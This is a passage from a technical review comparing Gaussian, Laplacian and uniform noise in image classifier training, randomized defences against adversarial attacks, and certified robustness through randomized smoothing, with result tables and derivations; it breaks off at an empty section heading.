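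Earlier results were more promising. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that training a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, or on speckle noise that scales with pixel brightness, generalized well to corruptions not used in training. They tuned σ carefully and left half of each batch clean. They note that an earlier study that found no such transfer used far stronger noise.

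The amount of noise in training seems to matter. When Wiemann and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with Gaussian noise in every pass through the data, the error on corruptions other than noise rose from 47.1% to 51.9%, and the clean error rose from 25.7% to 43.4%. With noise in every second pass, the error on those corruptions fell to 41.5%, and the clean error was 28.3%. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, found that a ResNet-18 gained most of its noise robustness when just 10% of the training images were noisy. They tested each network only on the kind of noise it had trained on, so their experiment doesn't show whether the robustness transfers to other kinds.

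In a follow-up, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) applied noise from five norms, L0, L0.5, L1, L2 and L-infinity, to patches of the training images. They left out noise types that occur in the test sets. Adding these patches to random erasing, which blanks out parts of an image, raised accuracy over 15 corruptions, including pixel noise, from 72.9% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.8% to 62.4% on CIFAR-100, but only from 26.4% to 27.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The gain thus still depended on the dataset, even though the method had changed.

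### Transformers

The networks in the 2023 study were all convolutional, meaning that they pass small filters over the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned one of each kind on ImageNet, with noise in one pass out of every few, and tested them on a standard set of corrupted images. The errors, in per cent, are:

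| Network | Noise in fine-tuning | Gaussian test noise | Salt-and-pepper test noise | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 80.2 | 79.7 | 67.2 |
| Transformer | Gaussian | 75.2 | 74.4 | 64.3 |
| Transformer | Salt-and-pepper | 76.7 | 77.5 | 65.7 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 93.5 | 93.5 | 88.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 92.7 | 92.9 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Salt-and-pepper | 92.0 | 92.3 | 86.2 |

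On the transformer, Gaussian training worked better than salt-and-pepper training even against salt-and-pepper noise. On the ResNet-50, salt-and-pepper training worked better against both. These results look very different from the earlier study, in which L0 had a special role. However, the ResNet-50 provides little evidence about transfer between noises, because fine-tuning made it slightly better at everything, and its errors fell by about as much on blur and weather as on noise. The transformer improved clearly more on noise than on other corruptions, so its training did transfer between the two noises, in both directions.

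Wiemann and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks benefit more from salt-and-pepper noise because they rely on local detail, and transformers more from Gaussian noise. But their WideResNet, a convolutional network, had a lower average corruption error on CIFAR-100 after Gaussian training (47.5%) than after salt-and-pepper training (49.3%). They also don't say that they matched the strengths of the two noises, so a difference in strength could partly explain either ranking.

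*HOLE* (2025), a paper on interpreting neural networks, also tests different kinds of noise at unmatched strengths. Its vision transformer lost 4.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and 34 points under salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels. The salt-and-pepper noise has a typical change of at least 0.158, over one and a half times that of the Gaussian noise, and this accounts for an unknown part of the difference in lost accuracy.

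Evidence on transfer from noise to other corruptions is mixed for transformers. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same type of transformer on Gaussian noise or on blur, and found that training on either gave almost no protection against the other. They used 10,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing, so they could easily have missed a gain of two or three points like the one in the table. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network with noise added to an inner layer. The noise imitated how one image change disturbs that layer, and it mostly gave little or no protection against other natural changes.

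None of these newer experiments includes Laplacian noise. The closest evidence for transformers comes from PRBench, where a small ViT trained with Gaussian noise kept most of its correct labels under Laplacian noise, though both kinds of noise were probably clamped.

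## Laplacian and Gaussian noise inside defences

In these defences, the classifier's owner adds the noise, rather than the tester as in a noise attack, and an attacker searches for a perturbation that causes an error despite it. The owner draws new noise for every prediction, so even an attacker who knows the distribution can't know the values. The defence works if the noise disrupts the attacker's perturbation more than it disrupts the picture.

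Three studies compare Laplacian and Gaussian noise inside defences, with different results. Dziedzic and Krishnan (*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2020) conclude that the noise's distribution matters less than its magnitude. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, 2019) report similar protection from both, with slightly higher accuracy for Laplacian noise when there is no attack. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (*Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, 2021) found in their experiments that Laplacian noise was clearly better against L1 attacks.

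### How noise undoes an attack

Dziedzic and Krishnan first attacked an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD, which reduced its accuracy from 93.56% to 0%. They then added noise to the attacked images and classified them again. Their plot of accuracy against the defence's L2 distortion (the length of the change it makes to the image) has curves for Gaussian noise, uniform noise and three kinds of image compression, but none for Laplacian noise. All five defences restore accuracy to about 85% at about the same distortion. On ImageNet, they restore a ResNet-50 to about 70%, compared with 76.13% without an attack.

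A recovery of 85% is more than a flat boundary would allow. The attacks were tuned to find the smallest sufficient perturbation, so an attacked image lies just across the boundary, and random noise would push it back over a flat boundary only half the time. As Paiton and colleagues found, however, the boundary of an ordinarily trained network tends to curve away from the image. Most random steps then lead out of the wrong class. If the noise has standard deviation s and the boundary has curvature κᵢ in direction i, the probability of returning to the right class is about

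$$\Phi\!\Big(\frac{s}{2}\sum_i\kappa_i\Big).$$

With s = 0.017, a probability of 85% requires an average curvature of only 0.04 per direction, which is the curvature of a ball of radius 25. Only the standard deviation of the noise matters, as in the earlier calculation for curved boundaries, so Laplacian noise should work as well as Gaussian noise here.

An attacker can defeat this defence by pushing the input further past the decision boundary. In an ImageNet example, Dziedzic and Krishnan enlarged the perturbation and found that fewer noise strengths restored the right label, until none did. The larger perturbations were still invisible to a human.

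### Attacks prepared against a different noise

An attacker who expects some kind of noise can prepare for it by passing each candidate image through noise during the search. Dziedzic and Krishnan prepared Carlini–Wagner attacks against one defence and tried them on others, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Attack prepared against | Gaussian defence | Uniform defence | Laplacian defence |
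|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.5 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.5 | 61.8 | 60.2 |
| Uniform noise | 30.2 | 48.1 | 51.6 |
| Laplacian noise | 23.8 | 39.2 | 46.7 |

Attacks prepared against Laplacian noise transfer best. They reduce the Gaussian defence's accuracy to 23.8%, less than half its accuracy under attacks prepared against Gaussian noise.

The three noises differed in strength, though. The supplement gives a noise level of 0.03 for Gaussian and Laplacian noise and 0.04 for uniform noise. On a sample ImageNet image, it lists an L2 length of 6.70 for Gaussian noise at level 0.03 and 3.16 for Laplacian noise at level 0.01. Per unit of level, the Laplacian noise is therefore 1.41 times as long, the same factor as when a tester sets b equal to σ. These lengths put the standard deviations in the CIFAR-10 test at about 0.0173 for Gaussian noise, 0.0231 for uniform noise and 0.0245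 for Laplacian noise.

The accuracies without an attack fit these estimates. They fall from 93.56% by 1.0, 2.0 and 2.2 points, roughly in proportion to the variance of the noise. At level 0.03, where uniform and Gaussian noise have the same length, accuracy is 92.59% with uniform noise and 92.53% with Gaussian noise.

Strength also explains most of the difference in transfer. Against the Gaussian defence, going from attacks prepared for Gaussian noise to those prepared for uniform noise lowers accuracy by 3.7 points for every 0.001 increase in the noise's standard deviation. Extending that line to the standard deviation of the Laplacian noise predicts an accuracy of 25.0%, close to the measured 23.8%. For the uniform and Laplacian defences, the same method predicts 44.7% and 49.5%, which are 5.6 and 2.8 points too high. These gaps may come from the shape of the noise, or accuracy may not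 fall in a straight line. Dziedzic and Krishnan say that attacks prepared for uniform noise transfer better than those for Gaussian noise because the uniform noise was stronger. The same reasoning applies to Laplacian noise, but the difference in strength can't be seen from its listed level.

The ImageNet results are harder to explain. The noise level was 0.03 for Laplacian noise and 0.04 for the other two, which brings the standard deviations within 6% of each other. Gaussian and uniform noise were interchangeable, and every pairing of the two left between 58.5% and 59.1%. But attacks prepared for Laplacian noise left the Gaussian defence with only 29.8%. A 6% difference in strength is unlikely to explain a 29-point drop. Either the shape of the noise had a large effect here or the listed Laplacian level is wrong. If the level was actually 0.04, for example, the Laplacian noise would have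 been 41% stronger than the others.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested RobustNet, a design that adds noise before every convolutional layer and trains the network with it. Gaussian, uniform and Laplacian noise made it equally robust to PGD. This is unsurprising, because each layer sums many noisy values, and the shape of the noise has little effect on the sum.

### What a network learns from the noise

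The networks in the transfer tests had never seen noise in training. Pinot and colleagues instead trained a Wide ResNet with noise on every image and kept the noise on at prediction time. They specify both noises by standard deviation. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so their standard deviation of 0.5 is 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, are:

| Noise | Standard deviation (0–1 scale) | No attack | L1 attack | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
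|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 38.4 |
| Gaussian | 0.005 | 95.4 | 19.3 | 29.4 | 40.8 |
| Laplacian | 0.005 | 95.5 | 20.8 | 31.3 | 38.9 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 82.4 | 44.8 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
| Laplacian | 0.25 | 84.6 | 46.4 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Without an attack, the two noises reduce accuracy equally when they are weak, but Laplacian noise reduces it less when they are strong. The difference is 0.6 percentage points at a standard deviation of 0.10, 1.5 at 0.16 and 2.2 at 0.25. By interpolation, Laplacian noise at the two highest strengths reduces accuracy as much as Gaussian noise that is about 15% weaker. On CIFAR-100, the figure is 9% to 12%.

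Estimation theory may explain this. Suppose that n neighbouring pixels have the same true brightness, which the network must estimate from their noisy values. The average has an error with standard deviation σ/√n under either noise. Under Laplacian noise, the median is better, and for large n its error is about σ/√(2n), which is 29% smaller. Under Gaussian noise, no unbiased estimate beats the average. A network that trains on Laplacian noise can learn to discount outliers much as a median does, and so recover more of the picture. Dziedzic and Krishnan's ResNet-18 had no chance to learn this, which may be why only the variance affected its accuracy without an attack.

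Patil and colleagues also trained their networks with the noise, at equal total variance, and their results fit the same explanation. Accuracy without an attack was 80.7% under Gaussian noise, 83.0% under Laplacian noise and 85.1% under uniform noise. Uniform noise helps to locate the original value in a different way, through its sharp limits. The order was the same when they changed the type of adversarial training.

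One experiment by Pinot and colleagues suggests the opposite. When they added noise after the network's first layer, at a listed standard deviation of 0.45, accuracy without an attack was 93.5% for Gaussian noise and 85.5% for Laplacian noise. Gaussian noise would have to be more than four times as strong to reduce accuracy to 85.5%. Neither the difference in shape nor a confusion between b and σ would explain such a large gap, so the two strengths were probably not on the same scale.

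### The Rényi bound

Pinot and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy an attacker can remove. They compare the distribution of the noisy image with and without the attacker's perturbation τ. If the two distributions overlap heavily, the network can rarely tell which one an image came from, so its answers must be similar in both cases. The Rényi divergence of order λ measures the difference between two densities g₁ and g₂:

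$$D_\lambda=\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\log\int g_2(z)\left(\frac{g_1(z)}{g_2(z)}\right)^{\lambda}dz.$$

It is zero for identical densities and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Nothing the network computes from the noisy image can increase it, so any bound ε on the divergence of the images also applies to the network's answers. For noise on the image, the proof gives

$$\varepsilon_{\text{Gauss}}=\frac{\lambda\|\tau\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{Laplace}}=\frac{\|\tau\|_1}{b}.$$

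The loss of accuracy under attack is then at most

$$1-e^{-\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[e^{-H(x)}\big],$$

where H(x) is the entropy of the network's answers to noisy copies of x. It is zero if every copy gets the same label and rises as the answers become more mixed. Stronger noise therefore lowers ε but raises H.

The bound is useful only for small perturbations. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, λ close to 1 and the favourable assumption that H = 0, an attack with an L2 norm of 0.1 can lower accuracy by at most 7.7 percentage points, but an attack with a norm of 0.5 could lower it by 86. Randomized smoothing gives much stronger guarantees with the same types of noise.

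For Laplacian noise of the same standard deviation, an L2 perturbation of 0.1 spread evenly over 3,072 values gives ε = 31, which guarantees nothing, mostly because the bound is loose. The actual divergence at order 1 is 0.16, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise.

Calculating the order-1 divergence exactly also shows where each noise has an advantage. If the attacker changes one input value by a, it is

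$$\text{Gaussian: }\frac{a^2}{2\sigma^2},\qquad \text{Laplacian: }\frac{a}{b}+e^{-a/b}-1.$$

At equal standard deviation, the Gaussian figure is smaller than the Laplacian one for changes of up to about 1.8 standard deviations, and larger beyond that. Gaussian noise is therefore better at hiding many small changes, and Laplacian noise at hiding a few large ones.

### How far to trust the attacks

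In the table above, neither noise has consistently higher measured accuracy under attack. With strong noise on CIFAR-10, Laplacian noise is 1.6 points ahead under the L1 attack, 2.9 points behind under L2 and practically level under L-infinity. On CIFAR-100, it is 0.8 points behind under L1, 1.0 point ahead under L2 and 2.1 points ahead under L-infinity.

The attacks were probably too weak to be conclusive. Pinot and colleagues averaged over 80 noise draws at each step, which is a sound way to attack a random defence. But their undefended network kept 38.4% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, whereas the undefended ResNet-18 in PRBench kept 0.0% under the same number. The L2 attack even became less effective with more steps, as accuracy with the weaker Laplacian noise rose from 18.4% after 20 steps to 31.3% after 60. This attack minimises the perturbation, so the extra steps probably brought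 the image closer to the decision boundary, where noise can more easily undo the attack.

For the same reason, the finding that noise outperforms adversarial training needs confirmation. At the two higher noise strengths, the noise defences kept 56.6% to 58.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for an adversarially trained network. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over many more draws would weaken their results.

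### Heavy tails and L1 attacks

A network adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations usually has little protection against L1 attacks, which can concentrate a large change on a few pixels. Patil and colleagues' method, SNAP, puts a noise layer in front of the network and leaves the adversarial training unchanged. Every ten passes through the data, SNAP measures which input values an L2 attack changes most and gives those values more of the noise. The noise variances always add up to 160, which would be a standard deviation of about 0.23 per value if the noise were spread evenly.

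The evaluation used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and PGD attacks with 100 steps and ten random restarts, averaging over eight noise draws at each step. The budgets were 0.031 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The accuracies for a ResNet-18, in per cent, are:

| Noise added to L-infinity adversarial training | No attack | L-infinity attack | L2 attack | L1 attack | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
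| None | 84.6 | 48.8 | 62.3 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Gaussian | 80.7 | 45.7 | 66.9 | 34.6 | 31.9 |
| Uniform | 85.1 | 42.7 | 66.7 | 28.6 | 26.6 |
| Laplacian | 83.0 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 40.1 | 35.6 |

The last column shows how many images withstand every attack. Laplacian noise gives 5.5 points more accuracy than Gaussian noise under the L1 attack, but the two are within two points of each other under the L2 and L-infinity attacks. Accuracy typically varied by about half a point across repeated training runs of the Laplacian version, so the L1 difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With L2 adversarial training, the L1 difference shrinks to 2.6 points.

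The strength of the noise still has a larger effect than its shape. As Patil and colleagues increased the total variance of the Laplacian noise, accuracy under the L1 attack rose from 31% to 47%, while accuracy without an attack fell by about five points.

Patil and colleagues attribute the advantage of Laplacian noise to its heavy tails. Noise with more extreme values looks more like a strong L1 attack, so training on it prepares the network better. With evenly spread noise of this strength, about 139 of the 3,072 Laplacian values would exceed 0.5 in size, compared with about 88 Gaussian values and no uniform ones. When they counted the large values in their actual noise, Laplacian noise again had the most and uniform noise the fewest. Accuracy under the L1 attack followed the same order.

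To test this explanation, they rotated the noise so that its independent components lay along the main patterns of variation in the training images instead of along single pixels. Each pixel then received a weighted sum of many components, which is close to normally distributed whatever the original distribution. Accuracy under the L1 attack fell to 29.8% for Gaussian noise, 27.8% for uniform noise and 28.5% for Laplacian noise, so Laplacian noise no longer had an advantage.

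However, the rotation changed more than the shape of the noise. Rotated noise is correlated between pixels and does more damage to the picture, so Patil and colleagues had to cut the total variance from 160 to 60 to keep accuracy on unattacked images above 81%. Gaussian noise, whose shape hardly changes under rotation, also lost 4.8 points under the L1 attack. The 11.6-point fall for Laplacian noise is therefore larger than the effect of its tails alone. The narrowing of the spread between the three distributions, from 11.5 points to 2.0, is better evidence of that effect.

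Laplacian noise could help by hiding the attacker's changes or by training the network to tolerate them. At this noise strength, hiding can't be the main reason. If an attacker uses the L1 budget of 12 to change twelve values from 0 to 1, the order-1 divergence is about 62 under Laplacian noise and 115 under Gaussian noise, both far too large for the noise to conceal the attack. The network must have learned in training to give less weight to isolated extreme values.

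### Reconciling the three studies

The three results are mostly compatible because the experiments differed in how much the shape of the noise could affect the outcome. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared the noises under L2 and L-infinity attacks, and their transfer tests used networks trained without noise. Pinot and colleagues trained their networks with noise, but their L1 attack searched for small perturbations. Patil and colleagues combined training on noise with a strong L1 attack and found the largest difference between the two noises. The large Laplacian effect in the ImageNet transfer test remains unexplained.

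A better test would train networks on each noise at equal standard deviation, then defend each one with both noises at prediction time. If the L1 advantage comes from training, a network trained on Laplacian noise should keep most of that advantage when defended with Gaussian noise. The attacks would need fixed budgets in all three norms and enough noise draws that adding more no longer lowers the accuracy.

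### Gaussian noise with a filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 and then smooth the image with a bilateral filter. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are nearby and similar in colour, which preserves edges. For a small network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under an L-infinity attack was 0.2% without a defence, 1.0% with the filter alone, 25.5% with the noise alone and 36.5% with both. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the combination was no better than noise alone under that attack.

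Stalder and colleagues also added the noise and filter to adversarially trained networks. Their largest network reached 74.3% accuracy under standard AutoAttack and 73.0% under a version that averages over the noise. The averaging made more difference to a smaller network trained for a shorter time. With the defence, that network's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.6% under standard AutoAttack, but it was only 63.7% when the attack averaged over the noise, so most of the apparent gain arose because the standard attack did not account for randomness.

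They did not test Laplacian noise, which this filter might handle less well. A bilateral filter gives little weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it tends to leave isolated extreme values in place. A median filter would remove more of them.

To compare defences, Stalder and colleagues propose holding constant what they call the adversarial volume:

$$V_a(x)=\int_{B(x,r)}\mathbf 1\big[f(z)\neq h(z)=f(x)\big]\,dz.$$

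Here B(x, r) is the ball of radius r around the image, f is the network and h is a human's classification. The integral measures the volume of the region where the network changes its answer but a human would not. For a fixed volume, the worst arrangement of the errors depends on the defence. Gaussian noise works well against thin filaments of error, because a random step usually leaves them, but badly against a compact ball. An ideal filter pulls images back towards their original, so its worst case is a filament that reaches close to the image. The two defences might therefore complement each other. For Laplacian noise, the worst region of a given volume would be an L1 ball instead of a round one, because the density of the noise depends on the L1 norm.

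Dividing the adversarial volume by the volume of the ball gives the error rate under noise drawn uniformly from that ball, as long as the noise wouldn't change a human's answer. For realistic attacks, that rate is too small to measure by sampling. If a CIFAR-10 image lies 0.1 from a flat boundary and r is 0.5, fewer than one random draw in 10²⁸ would cause an error. Testers therefore can't yet use the volume to set two attacks to equal strength, though it can help them reason about which errors a defence leaves.

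## Certified robustness from Laplacian, Gaussian and uniform noise

A defence's measured accuracy can fall as soon as someone finds a better attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this by turning accuracy under random noise into a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size, the certified radius. The radius depends on the noise distribution. Against an L1 attacker, uniform noise has given much better results than Laplacian noise, even though Laplacian noise seems the obvious choice because of its link to the L1 norm.

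### From accuracy under noise to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base classifier. To classify an image x, the program adds fresh noise to many copies of it, runs the base classifier on each and returns the commonest answer. This vote is a classifier in its own right, the smoothed classifier. Let p be the probability that the base classifier gives the top class on a noisy copy of x. (In this section, p is always a probability and never the index of a norm.)

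The guarantee needs p for each image separately, because an average accuracy of 90% under noise could come from 90% of images that never fail and 10% that always do. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling and uses a cautious lower bound. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) uses 64 draws to find the top class and 100,000 more to bound p, with a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If all 100,000 draws agree, the bound is about 0.99993. If the bound is ½ or less, the image gets no certificate.

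Now suppose an attacker changes x to x + δ. The noisy copies scatter around a new centre, but the old and new clouds overlap, and the base classifier treats a given noisy image z the same way whichever cloud it came from. The attacker can therefore change the vote only by making the base classifier's errors more common. If q is the density of the noise, the errors at z become more common by the factor

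$$\frac{q(z-x-\delta)}{q(z-x)}.$$

The worst base classifier with a given p makes all its errors where this ratio is largest. The certified radius is the largest shift for which even that classifier still returns the top class more than half the time.

### Three densities, three radii

For Laplacian noise, the argument takes two lines. The ratio of the densities is exp((‖z−x‖₁ − ‖z−x−δ‖₁)/b), and by the triangle inequality it can't exceed exp(‖δ‖₁/b). The error probability therefore grows from 1 − p to at most (1 − p)exp(‖δ‖₁/b), which stays below ½ as long as

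$$\|\delta\|_1 < b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

For example, if p = 0.99, errors would have to become 50 times as common to change the vote, so the certified L1 radius is b ln 50, or 3.91b.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio has no upper limit, but it depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, show that the worst base classifier is therefore a linear one, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To be wrong with probability 1 − p, it must have its boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, so the vote can't change if

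$$\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Ford and colleagues use the same formula to estimate the distance to the boundary, but their estimate is exact only for linear classifiers. With smoothing, a linear classifier is the worst case, so the formula gives a lower limit on that distance for the smoothed version of any network.

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives the certified radius for uniform noise between −γ and γ. The noisy copies of an input fill a cube with sides of length 2γ. Shifting the input by δ moves the cube off at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/2γ of its original volume. In the worst case, the base classifier is right everywhere in the part left behind and wrong everywhere in the newly covered part, so p drops by that fraction. The certified L1 radius is therefore 2γ(p − ½), which can never exceed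 γ, however stable the classifier is. Lee and colleagues considered it inadequate for this reason.

Yang and colleagues derive all three L1 radii from one rule. For independent noise values with a log-concave density, the radius is the number that a single noise value stays below with probability p. The worst case for an L1 attack is thus a base classifier that depends on only one pixel, with the attacker putting the whole perturbation on that pixel. The Laplacian radius is the earlier error formula for a linear classifier with one non-zero weight, solved for the distance.

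### Gaussian against Laplacian noise for an L1 attacker

The L2 norm of a perturbation never exceeds its L1 norm, so a Gaussian certificate for an L2 radius also holds for the same L1 radius. It can't be stretched any further, since the two norms are equal when the attacker changes one pixel. This allows a direct comparison. At a standard deviation of 1, the certified L1 radii are as follows:

| Probability of the top class | Gaussian | Laplacian | Uniform |
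|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 2.77 | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 4.39 | 1.73 |

All the radii scale with the standard deviation, so the order in each row is the same at any noise strength. Laplacian noise gives a larger radius than Gaussian noise only when p exceeds about 95.4%, which means only for images on which the network is very stable under the noise. Uniform noise gives the largest radius for p up to about 93%.

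This comparison also depends on how equal strength is defined. If b = σ = 1, instead of the standard deviations being equal, the Laplacian radii would be 1.61 at p = 0.9 and 3.91 at p = 0.99. Laplacian noise would then appear better than Gaussian noise for p above about 0.73, but only because its standard deviation would be larger.

For classifiers that combine many pixels, these L1 certificates are much smaller than the true distance to the boundary. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, an image at an L2 distance of 0.1 from the boundary is at an L1 distance of 5.54. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 certifies an L1 radius of only 0.1, and Laplacian noise of the same standard deviation certifies 0.08. The certificates are this small because they are computed from p alone, and a classifier that depends on a single pixel could have the same p.

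Against an L-infinity attacker, who changes every pixel slightly, Laplacian noise does worse than Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues give its certified radius as approximately bΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, which is 29% smaller than the Gaussian radius at equal standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius for a CIFAR-10 image is 2.7 grey levels with Gaussian noise and 1.9 with Laplacian noise. Both are well below the usual attack budget of 8 grey levels.

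### Where the guarantees came from

The first certificates of this kind came from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics from a database without revealing any person's record. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely alters the distribution of its output. The usual way to achieve this is to add Laplacian or Gaussian noise. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* introduced PixelDP, which treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If the classifier's noisy scores are differentially private, a small change to the image cannot alter their averages by much, so the class with the highest average keeps that position if its lead is large enough. PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, where it guaranteed 60% accuracy against L2 attacks of size up to 0.1.

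The privacy inequalities give smaller radii than necessary, especially for Gaussian noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) improved on them using the Rényi divergence. For two classes, the paper's bound for Laplacian noise becomes the formula above as the order of the divergence goes to infinity. Yang and colleagues credit Teng, Lee and Yuan with the full Laplacian result. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact Gaussian radius and proved that no larger one can be certified from p alone.

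With two classes, p = 0.99 and noise of standard deviation 1 on the image itself, the three stages of the theory give these radii:

| Proof | Laplacian noise, L1 radius | Gaussian noise, L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 1.62 | 0.55 |
| Li and colleagues | 2.77 | 1.91 |
| Best possible | 2.77 | 2.33 |

At this p, PixelDP's inequalities give Laplacian noise almost three times the certified radius of Gaussian noise, but the true advantage is 19%, so most of the apparent difference came from the proofs rather than the noise.

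Cohen and colleagues applied the Gaussian radius to ImageNet and achieved a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Larger radii require stronger noise, which lowers ordinary accuracy, from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

### Why the best shape for an L1 attacker is a cube

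Yang and colleagues asked which noise gives the largest radius against a given attacker. They started with noise spread evenly over a region of fixed volume. When the attacker shifts the region slightly, the volume left behind is the length of the shift times the area of the region's shadow in that direction. A good region therefore has small shadows in the directions where the attacker can shift it furthest. For an L1 attacker, these are the pixel axes, because changing one pixel gives the longest shift for a given L1 budget.

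In two dimensions, a square with an area of 1 and sides along the axes is 1 unit wide. A circle of the same area is 1.13 wide, and an L1 ball, which is a square standing on its tip, is 1.41 wide. If the attacker changes one pixel by 0.01, each shape shifts by that amount and no longer covers 1% of the original upright square, 1.13% of the circle or 1.41% of the tilted square. The differences grow with the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, the figures are 1% for a cube, about 1.65% for a round ball and 2.7% for an L1 ball. The L1 ball does worst because its corners stick out along the pixel axes, which makes it wide for its volume.

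The general theorem covers densities that are symmetric about zero and satisfy mild smoothness conditions. Among those whose level sets enclose the same volumes, the best one has level sets shaped like a Wulff crystal, which physicists use to describe how crystals minimize surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a cube for an L1 attacker and a round ball for an L2 attacker. For an L-infinity attacker it is a complicated polytope, but Yang and colleagues show that a round ball is a good substitute in high dimensions.

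The theorem applies only to very small shifts and to images with p close to ½, which the smoothed classifier barely gets right. Fixing the volumes is not the same as fixing the standard deviation, although both give the same order here. Near p = ½, each additional percentage point of p adds 0.035 to the certified L1 radius for uniform noise of standard deviation 1, 0.025 for Gaussian noise and 0.014 for Laplacian noise. Laplacian noise adds the least because of its sharp peak at zero. At p = 0.99, the theorem gives no reason to prefer uniform noise, which has the smallest radius in the table.

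In *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) instead tried to improve certification by changing the distribution of the noise vector's length. They argue that Laplacian and Gaussian noise are inefficient in high dimensions because almost no noisy copies lie close to the original image, and they propose densities with more weight near the centre. Yang and colleagues tested such densities and found that the extra weight reduced the certified radius at equal variance. After tuning, those with spherical level sets only matched Gaussian noise against L2 attacks. The shape of the level sets seems to matter more than the distribution of lengths.

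### Certified accuracy with each noise

Yang and colleagues trained networks on each noise at a range of matched standard deviations, and for each L1 radius reported the best result. The certified accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Dataset | Noise | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Laplacian | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |
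| CIFAR-10 | Uniform, stability training | 70 | 60 | 47 | 39 | 28 |
| ImageNet | Laplacian | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| ImageNet | Uniform, stability training | 60 | 55 | 48 | 43 | 39 |

Stability training penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an image and its noisy copy. Yang and colleagues plot the Gaussian results as curves instead of listing them. They report that uniform noise was significantly better than both Gaussian and Laplacian noise. Other densities with cube-shaped level sets but unbounded tails did about as well as uniform noise, which suggests that the shape of the level sets matters more than the tails.

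The larger certified radius explains only part of the gain. Yang and colleagues attribute much more of it to training, because convolutional networks learned to classify images with uniform noise more easily than images with Laplacian or Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation. The three noises gave identical accuracy in a fully connected network, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Uniform noise had an advantage in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and a larger one in a Wide ResNet. The advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues rotated the noise out of line with the pixel axes, much as the advantage of Laplacian noise did in Patil and colleagues' rotation test.

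They also trained networks on one noise and tested them on another, at a standard deviation of 0.5. Every network was most accurate on the noise it had trained on, so at this strength a network's ability to remove noise does depend on the noise's shape.

These results seem to conflict with those of Patil and colleagues, who found Laplacian noise the best of the three against L1 attacks and uniform noise the worst. However, they measured accuracy under actual attacks, where a network benefits from having learned to ignore isolated extreme values. A certificate doesn't reflect this benefit, because it is calculated from p alone, using the worst case for everything else about the network.

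### Splitting instead of adding

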